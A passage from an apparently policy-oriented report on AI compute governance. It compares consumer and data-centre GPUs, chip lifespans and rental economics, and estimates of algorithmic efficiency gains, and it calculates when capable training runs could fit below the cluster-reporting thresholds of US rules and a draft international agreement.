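The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for a pre-training run on Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300. That is about 470 TFLOP/s per chip, only two to two and a half times what each RTX 5090 achieved at Tsinghua, although the B300's 16-bit peak is almost 11 times as high. The comparison favours the RTX 5090, because the Tsinghua team trained a small model and did 72% of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Still, it suggests that peak speeds can exaggerate the newest chips' lead.

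The Tsinghua run's fall from 73% to 59% shows that the links have an effect even with a small model. When the team moved from 24 cards to 96, the cards spent more of their time averaging gradients.

Developers can work around the limited memory of consumer chips. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s at 51% utilisation by moving data in and out of the computer's ordinary memory. But the machine processed only 3,400 tokens a second. At that speed, a full run would take about six years under the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

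Consumer cards can do more when the developer starts from a trained model. Using the same software, Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 6% to about 36%. Such fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

Luo and colleagues put the cost of their run at $6,900, or $0.31 per card-hour, and calculated that the RTX 5090 does 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200. They compared their own cost of hardware and electricity, spread over five years, with the $4.00 an hour that a cloud company charges for an H200. By the same method, owning an H100 costs about $0.92 an hour if the purchase price is $35,000, including its share of the servers and network. Matching its 16-bit speed with RTX 5090s costs $1.46 an hour. The saving therefore comes from owning the hardware,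 and a large buyer who could get H100s at that price would spend less by choosing them over RTX 5090s. The Tsinghua team could not obtain Nvidia's newest data-centre chips because of cost and policy restrictions.

### How long data-centre chips last

Cloud providers usually retire chips that still work. Microsoft's Azure retired Nvidia's V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and both Azure and Google had dropped the older K80 after about seven (Zeoli, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, 2026). GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay get intensive use for five or six years and then lighter use for several more (*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, 2026).

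The failure data don't support some investors' claim of a much shorter life of one to three years, which goes back to an unnamed Google architect in 2024. Zeoli cites records from an American university supercomputer whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s a year. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, GPU faults interrupted the run often enough to suggest that 9% of the chips would fail each year, but most of those interruptions needed only a restart.

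Chips can also remain reliable after they are resold. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 128 second-hand V100s for a year to answer users' questions with language models, and only one GPU failed permanently. They had tested the chips first and discarded the weak ones, so an average batch of old chips would do somewhat worse.

Cloud companies spread the price of a server over its assumed useful life, usually five or six years, and record the cost as depreciation. IntuitionLabs notes that Amazon cut that period from six years to five for part of its fleet in January 2025. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry claimed that large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

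Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gave economic reasons to expect a shorter chip life. It argued that Nvidia's data-centre sales had outgrown demand for older chips, and that because each new generation did more work per watt, an owner short of power would do better to replace an H100 than to keep running it. Rents for the H100 and A100 had fallen to $2.10 and $1.35 an hour respectively, which Princeton CITP considered barely above their operating cost.

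But short-term A100 rents then rose by 20% between March and September 2026, and the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90%, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. Ornn sells price data, but other evidence supports its finding. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Princeton CITP's argument could still prove right if new chips become plentiful enough to push rents back down.

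Resale prices fall steadily at first and then steeply. According to Cao and colleagues, the 40-gigabyte A100 cost $12,000 in 2020 and about $1,900 second-hand in March 2026. That is an average fall of 27% a year, close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. The older V100 fell from $10,000 in 2018 to $60, an average of 48% a year.

Cao and colleagues put the March 2026 cost of a complete 128-chip V100 system like theirs at $22,000. Its peak speed is 16,000 TFLOP/s, just above the draft agreement's limit of 15,824. Sixteen new H100s with almost the same peak speed cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A threshold in operations per second treats the two systems alike, while a threshold in dollars would miss the older one. The two systems aren't equally useful, however, because the V100s have only 16 gigabytes of memory each and much slower links.

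Far more capacity will follow. Epoch AI's sales and price figures imply that buyers bought about 4.3 million H100s and H200s between 2023 and 2025, enough for more than 40 clusters at the US threshold of 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision. If cloud providers keep these chips as long as they kept the V100, they will retire most of them between 2031 and 2033.

### When an old chip costs more to run than a new one

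An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep using it as long as its running cost per FLOP is lower than the full cost per FLOP of a newer chip. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour. Electricity is only $0.05 of that, and data-centre space is almost all the rest. Space is expensive because data centres charge largely for the power and cooling a chip needs.

The table assumes that running costs are proportional to a chip's power draw, which gives $0.30 an hour for a V100 and $0.70 for an H100. The last column shows the rental price below which a B200 (2,250 TFLOP/s at 16-bit) would cost less per FLOP than running the old chip.

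| Old chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Running cost per hour | Cost per H100-equivalent-hour | Break-even B200 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | $0.30 | $2.37 | $5.40 |
| A100 | 312 | $0.40 | $1.27 | $2.90 |
| H100 | 989 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $1.60 |

How long a chip stays worth running depends heavily on the rental price of newer chips. In the summer of 2026, a B200 rented for about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, according to Digital Citizen. At that price, V100s were no longer worth running for 16-bit work, while A100s could still do the work for about half the cost. By late November, the B200's rental price had risen to $9.52 an hour, which made even V100s worth running again.

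Shorter number formats put old chips at a disadvantage. Neither the V100 nor the A100 supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which doubles the B200's peak speed. For a developer who got the full benefit, the A100's break-even would rise to $5.80, so it too would have been close to retirement that summer. Gains in practice are smaller. Luo and colleagues trained only 1.36 times as fast with 8-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit, which would put the break-even at about $3.90.

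Cao and colleagues found old chips less competitive when the models were large. On a 70-billion-parameter model, their 128 V100s produced 1,500 tokens a second, while eight B200s produced 37,000. Over three years, each token cost about 1.5 times as much on the V100s as on H100s at Chinese electricity prices, and almost three times as much at American prices. These tests measured inference rather than training, but memory and the links between chips constrain old chips in both.

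A developer who rents saves no money by using old chips. An A100 rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026, so matching the 16-bit speed of one H100 with A100s cost $3.20 to $5.00 an hour. An H100 cost $2.74 an hour in EconoTimes' October transaction index. At these prices, the GPT-4-size run would cost $54 million to $84 million on rented A100s and $46 million on H100s.

### What counts as an AI chip

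Any rule that covers "AI chips" has to define them. The simplest way is by product class, covering chips sold for data centres and exempting gaming cards, but these classes overlap in speed. In *Asuka-FM*, the same training job ran almost twice as fast on an RTX 4090 gaming card as on an A40, an older Nvidia data-centre card. The RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia sells for workstations, has 1.6 times the 16-bit speed of an A100 and more memory than a standard H100.

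A definition based on speed avoids this problem but must specify how to measure speed. According to Luo and colleagues, Nvidia limits the RTX 5090 to half its possible speed when the chip adds up results in 32 bits, as training normally requires. An RTX 5090 is 0.21 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed in that mode, but 0.42 by its 4-bit speed converted to TPP.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents and also asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, the drafters considered registering every such chip but thought few would remain unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters. The international agency that the treaty would create could change the cluster limit, and the notes mention eight H100-equivalents as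 a possibility.

According to the notes, the rule would have little effect on hobbyists, because very few people own more than 16 H100s and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. This is convincing for gamers, since it takes 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit when measured by 16-bit speed, and a single card is well below the threshold for monitoring sales.

Universities have more reason to worry. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the 96 cards at Tsinghua, about 20 H100-equivalents, would have to be in a monitored facility. The training run also exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires monitoring. It produced only a small model, and the team published its data, code and parameters. The notes suggest moving small clusters into larger data centres and letting their owners use them remotely, much like renting from a cloud company. A laboratory that chose gaming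 cards to save money might lose some of the saving. The American threshold of 10^20 OP/s would not affect such a laboratory, since reaching it would take about 477,000 RTX 5090s at 16-bit precision.

The draft will affect ordinary buyers more if its limits stay fixed. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster at 16-bit precision than the RTX 4090, which came out a little over two years earlier. At that pace, a top gaming card would match an H100 in about 2039. If gaming cards instead improved by 36% a year, the average Rahman found for AI hardware, one would match an H100 in 2030. The sales rule would then cover individual gamers, and 17 of their cards would exceed the cluster limit. Exempting gaming cards by name would spare their owners, but it would also exempt chips as fast as the H100s the draft was written to control.

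## Better algorithms: why the compute needed for a given capability falls

Better hardware lowers the price of each operation, while better algorithms and training data lower C, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. With a lower C, a dangerous training run can be done on a cluster that falls below a reporting threshold set in operations per second.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The peak speed of the cluster needed would fall from 9.9 × 10^18 OP/s to about 10^18. Newer estimates of the yearly reduction range from about twofold to 60-fold.

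### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Suppose an old method takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model, and a new method takes 10^23 FLOP to train an equally capable one. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Researchers estimate such gains from graphs, statistical models or experiments.

To estimate the yearly reduction from a graph, a researcher picks a test score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and plots their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the estimate. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this pair implies a 5^12-fold reduction a year, or about 240-million-fold.

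Statistical models use more of the data but need more assumptions. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted this equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log10(C) + time effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. The fitted value of b is 0.79, so ten times more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79. Models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher on this scale than models from the first third with the same compute and the same kind of developer. Achieving that gain with compute alone would have taken 10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute. The two groups are about 20 months apart, so this is about 3.5× a year. But models from the middle third already scored 0.70 higher than those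 from the first, so the equation shows no further progress in the last third, which makes the yearly figure fragile.

The cleanest comparison is an experiment in which researchers train models with old and new methods on the same data, but nobody can afford to run one at the scale of the leading models.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that the study treated all developers as equally efficient at any one time, which could make its growth rate up to nine times too high, or much too low. With updated data, the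 interval widened to 1.5× to 64× a year.

Studies of newer models mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, combined many tests into one scale of capability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 6 each year. That estimate depends heavily on how Meta's Llama models improved with compute, and only 12 of them were available.

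The highest estimate is from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, who is also the first author of the draft agreement, measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached, rather than how much better algorithms improve the best models. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a reporting threshold because it determines how soon a smaller cluster can repeat a dangerous run. Scher drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at a dozen levels of capability. The slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of about 60×.

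A critic replied that a spread this wide made the method unreliable and blamed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for models of their ability. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×. The median is therefore the safer figure, though it may still be too high because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests.

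| Source | Evidence | Reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined scale of capability | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | – |
| Ho (2026) | Personal judgement of the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

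Scher's range accompanies an overall judgement of 20× a year, which also takes other studies into account. Ho's 10× includes post-training improvements, which the 2024 study left out.

Other recent figures are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4×, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes a weighted average of four estimates and gets about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. But half the weight in that average goes to the cost of running finished models, which can fall at a different rate from training costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running models had fallen by about 3× a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

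A cautious assumption is that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, and a factor of 10 is plausible. After three years, the compute needed would have fallen 27-fold at the lower rate and 1,000-fold at the higher one.

### Why the estimates disagree

One dispute is about how scale affects algorithmic gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. At that scale, they could account for efficiency gains of less than 100×, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000× for the same period.

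They attribute most of the difference to innovations that save more compute in larger runs. The most important was the Transformer, a network design that replaced the older LSTM after 2017. If the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the Transformer's to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is greater than a, the saving over an LSTM run of compute C grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

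The trend gives a 352× saving in compute when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a saving of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The extrapolation is long, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and did not test improvements in data.

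If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress would have cut the compute needed by only about 20×, less than the 32× improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware over the same period. A limit on the size of runs would then also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer reach the scale at which some innovations help.

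Data quality may matter more than algorithms. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's training a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it now generated by other models. One filtered dataset reportedly reduced the compute needed by 10×, although most of the older web datasets in the same comparison were within 3× of one another.

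Distillation, which uses a stronger model to train a weaker one, makes the fall in compute look even larger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer had used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10^21 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. That larger model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, more than Flan-UL2.

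Scher counts the savings from distilled models because developers will normally have existing models to learn from. This is reasonable for estimating how quickly a known capability spreads, but misleading for a capability that no model has yet, since there is nothing to distil it from.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is the hardest part to measure, because developers rarely disclose how much compute it takes. An Epoch AI study from 2025 found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this with the gain from the Transformer. Part of the saving only shifts compute from training to use, since these models do more computation each time they answer. Scher counts only pre-training compute, reasoning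 that post-training added less than 10% for most of the models in the data. Grok 4 was an exception, and the approximation will get worse if developers keep expanding post-training.

### Training GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from 2019, shows how hardware and algorithms combine. The programmer Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small open-source training program that can now produce a model of the same quality in about three hours. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures:

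| | 2019 | January 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | 4× |
| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | 55× |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221× |
| Price per chip-hour | $8 | About $3 | 2.7× |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | About 590× |

The new model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a combined measure of 22 tests, so the comparison holds capability roughly constant.

Google's TPU v3 peaks at 123 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision and the H100 at 989, about eight times as much. Faster chips therefore account for a factor of 8 in the 221× fall in chip-hours. Everything else accounts for a factor of about 27, or 1.6× a year over seven years.

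This split may understate the software gains. In 2019, Google's list price of $8 an hour was for a board with four TPU v3 chips, so the 32 "chips" were probably 32 boards. An H100 is only twice as fast as one of those boards, which would leave a factor of about 110 for everything else, or 2× a year. The total cost is the same either way.

"Everything else" also includes higher utilisation, which saves chip-hours but doesn't reduce C. If utilisation doubled between 2019 and 2026, C fell by about 14× on the first count and 55× on the second. Neither Karpathy's figures nor the chips' peak speeds show how much utilisation changed.

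The GPT-2 figures may understate or overstate progress at the frontier because the model is so small. They understate it if large runs gain more from new algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. They may overstate it because small runs are easier to improve. Anyone with a rented server can test an idea on a three-hour run, and many people have, but a company can't repeat a $100 million run hundreds of times to find the best settings. Nanochat took many of its improvements from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The new run also fits on one server, so it avoids the communication delays that slow large clusters. Some of the gains from small models do carry over to larger ones. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most of the progress in a contest with a medium-sized model came from scaling up innovations from the small one.

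### Who benefits from better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how cheaper hardware and better algorithms affect developers of different sizes. Their model connects spending to performance in two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance, p. Better hardware improves f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. As either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys higher performance, including for the largest spenders.

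Suppose a capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A company whose budget allows 10^26 FLOP reaches that capability in about eight months, while one limited to 10^24 FLOP needs almost five years. By then, the larger company's run is equivalent to 2 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, still 100 times the smaller company's. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest spenders will usually encounter new dangers first, and that governments can prepare in the time before others catch up.

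The evidence mostly supports them for general-purpose models. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The result is weaker because they excluded reasoning models and relied on an outside estimate for GPT-4.5. That estimate, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's summary. But compute remained the main factor when they left out the outside estimates.

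However, the lead is short. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate such gaps by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag closer to eight months.

Even an eight-month lag is shorter than the difference in spending would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With a tenth of the compute, a developer would trail by about two years if efficiency improved 3× a year, and by one year if it improved 10×. Distillation from the leaders' models may partly explain why the actual lag is shorter.

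A new danger can also appear outside the largest companies. Specialised models can need far less compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 from the same year. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for training runs of biological models. Efficiency also varies among developers. Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61× between companies, and of 41× between the more and less efficient models of the same company.

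A leading company may also train a dangerous model and notice the danger only after release. If it publishes the parameters, or someone steals them, others can use the model without training it themselves. A cluster report would show where the original run could have taken place but not who has the model now.

### What counts as a run of concern

Regulators can define a dangerous run as one above a fixed number of FLOP, one that produces a model with a particular capability, or one close to the largest in the world. The compute needed to qualify changes differently over time under each of these definitions. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and assumes that the largest runs keep growing by about 5× a year.

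| Run of concern | Yearly change in compute | Compute in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP | None | 10^26 FLOP |
| Fixed capability | Falls 3× to 10× | 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Fixed distance from the largest run | Rises 5× | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

Most laws use a fixed number of FLOP because it is easy to apply. A developer can calculate C before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for using FLOP in the draft agreement. But models both above and below a fixed threshold keep getting more capable as algorithms improve.

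BIS came closer to measuring distance from the frontier, since it set its training-run threshold above the compute used for almost every model then in use. About 30 models are expected to exceed that threshold by early 2027, so it no longer singles out the leaders and would have to rise to do so.

The draft agreement limits compute in order to limit capability. Its drafters don't know how much compute a dangerous model would take, so as a precaution they set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, below what the leading models of 2025 used. They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only methods that predate the agreement. If those restrictions worked, a given number of FLOP would keep producing roughly the same capability.

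Without such restrictions, a threshold meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the necessary runs would eventually fit on small, unmonitored clusters, and that limits on compute would stop working altogether if a single consumer GPU were enough. The findings on scale suggest that this progress could slow as runs get smaller. Distillation could offset the slowdown, because it has produced some of its largest savings in small models.

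## When a run of concern would fit below a threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. A dangerous run fits on an unreported cluster once that falling requirement drops below the largest run such a cluster can complete. The equation for the size of a run also gives this maximum. Replace N × P, the cluster's total peak speed, with the reporting threshold R:

C_max = R × U × T

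U is again the utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. The formula doesn't include the speed of a single chip, so faster chips don't change C_max if the law states R in operations per second. R and U must refer to the same number format.

The table applies the formula to both ends of the range. It assumes 40% utilisation for the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s. For the threshold of 16 H100s in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, it uses the agreement's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

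| Length of run | Largest run below 10^20 OP/s (FLOP) | Largest run on 16 H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

### The American threshold

A cluster just below the cluster threshold in Biden's order can reach the order's run threshold, 10^26 operations, in 29 days. GPT-4's training run, which ended before Biden issued the order in October 2023, lasted about three times as long. So from the start, some clusters below the cluster threshold could exceed the run threshold.

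The threshold would have needed to be 3.2 × 10^19 OP/s to cover every cluster that could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is about 32,500 H100s at 16-bit precision, instead of 101,000. To cover every cluster that could complete the same run in almost nine months, the threshold would have needed to be about 11,000 H100s.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and estimated the training compute of 25 of them. The largest was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster just below the order's threshold could complete a run of that size in 133 days, so it could have trained any of the 25 models in less than five months. It would need 145 days for the slightly larger Grok 4.

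The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register also had a run threshold that applied whatever the size of the cluster, so it still covered runs that fell into this gap. The cluster report mattered as a check on companies that kept quiet about a run, but that check would have failed if the company trained slowly on a medium-sized cluster.

In practice, the leading companies have not trained slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that these companies' biggest clusters have had about ten times the speed that the biggest runs needed. A threshold well above the minimum therefore still covers companies that train quickly, but it does not reliably identify who else could do the same run more slowly.

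### Why the draft agreement uses 16 H100s

The draft agreement bases its cluster threshold on the training runs it regulates. It requires monitoring of runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^24. According to the drafters' notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, 16 H100s would reach the lower figure in 7.3 days and the higher one in two years. Someone with that many undeclared chips could therefore do a run that should be monitored, but a prohibited run would be "somewhat impractical".

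The drafters accept the first of these risks. They think training on the scale of 16 H100s probably poses little danger as long as the agreement also bans research into better AI methods.

The drafters set the limit no lower than 16 because of the effect on hobbyists and because small clusters are hard to find. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They describe the limit of 16 as challenging to enforce and thought a lower one would be less feasible still. Lowering it to eight, an option they leave open, would double the time a prohibited run takes, to four years.

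MIRI concedes in its explanation of the FLOP thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". It relies instead on the length of the run, because training for 730 days would be unprecedented and somebody might notice.

The two-year figure assumes that each H100 runs at half its 8-bit peak speed, which equals its full 16-bit peak. The drafters acknowledge that this is optimistic. DeepSeek averaged only about a third of that speed per chip when it trained V3, and at that rate 16 H100s would take almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Assuming a high speed is cautious here because the limit has to constrain even a skilled developer.

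The choice of chip can also shorten the run, depending on how inspectors apply the limit. If they count 16-bit speed, three Rubins stay below the limit and, at 50% of their 8-bit peak, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months. If they count TPP at 8 bits, an owner may have only one Rubin outside a monitored facility, and the same run would take over three and a half years.

### How long a run can usefully last

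Both cluster thresholds implicitly assume a limit on how long a training run lasts. The one in Biden's order matches the order's run threshold only if nobody trains for much more than a month, and the one in the draft agreement relies on nobody training for two years.

Known runs lie in between. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* examined 95 runs of known length, the longest of which took 4,320 hours, or six months, in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 90 to 165 days.

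Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) in a sample of 38 leading language models released since 2020. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in the size of the largest runs since 2018.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, gave an economic reason why this growth should stop. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline D. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting late means better chips for the same money. If the compute that a dollar buys per unit of time grows at a continuous rate g, a run that begins T years before the deadline gets a total amount of compute per dollar proportional to

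T × e^(g(D − T))

This is largest when T = 1/g. In a longer run, the developer loses more by being stuck with old hardware than it gains from the extra time.

Sevilla and colleagues put the growth of hardware price-performance at 0.281 a year, which makes the optimal training run about 3.6 years long. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer largely fixes its method when the run starts. Accounting for them shortens the optimal run to 1.2 years, and also accounting for growing budgets shortens it to 6.5 months. In a May 2026 version that lets the developer add new chips during the run, the optimal length is 10.2 months.

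With newer figures, of 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× for algorithms, Epoch AI gets

1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, the leading runs would reach this length around May 2027. The result is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, and at 10× a year the same calculation gives less than five months.

The evidence that developers reason this way is weak. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* found that the average run used a GPU model about two and a half years old, so most developers were not waiting for the best hardware. New chips also arrive a year or two apart, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A developer that buys chips can use them for something else afterwards, which the theory leaves out. The data were still consistent with all but the shortest of the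 theoretical limits on run length. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the drawbacks of releasing late, but that about a year should remain a rough upper bound while progress continues at its recent pace.

Another reason for large companies to keep runs short is that they need the chips for other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. Tying up that many for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's view, because OpenAI needs them for experiments and serving its users.

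If a developer has to keep its cluster's speed below a legal threshold, waiting for better chips saves money but doesn't allow any more compute. Only better algorithms make waiting worthwhile, and the optimal run length becomes 1/ln(a) years, where a is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. That is 11 months if a is 3 and a little over five months if it is 10.

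If an international agreement succeeded in stopping algorithmic research, *a* would be close to 1 and the optimal run length would have no upper limit. A two-year run would then be slow but not wasteful. The economic argument for short runs is therefore weakest under the conditions the draft agreement is meant to create. Its 16-chip limit would then depend on impatience and the risk of detection to discourage long runs.

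### When a known capability fits

Call the compute used by the first model with a capability C0. After t years, a developer needs C0 / a^t to match it. The run fits below the threshold when this equals C_max, which happens after

t = ln(C0 / C_max) / ln(a)

GPT-4.5 is a useful example, though MIRI doesn't regard the leading models of 2025 as dangerous yet. Epoch AI lists its training run at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so the compute needed to match GPT-4.5 would have to fall by a factor of 520 for a run to fit on them. Counting from the model's release, that takes 5.7 years if a is 3, which is late 2030, and 2.7 years if a is 10, which is late 2027.

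The next table repeats the calculation for other limits and run lengths, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The rates go from 2× a year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to the 20× that Scher expects for developers catching up with an existing capability.

| Cluster limit | Length of run | Years at 2× | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 20× |
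|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 90 days | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 16 H100s | 30 days | 10.6 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 H100s | 90 days | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 16 H100s | 1 year | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 H100s | 90 days | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 H100s | 90 days | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 H100s | 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s could have done the original run in 90 days, which is why the zeros appear. According to the draft, this is also roughly the smallest cluster that intelligence services could probably locate. Smaller clusters are harder to find, so the limits that would last longest would also be the hardest for governments to enforce.

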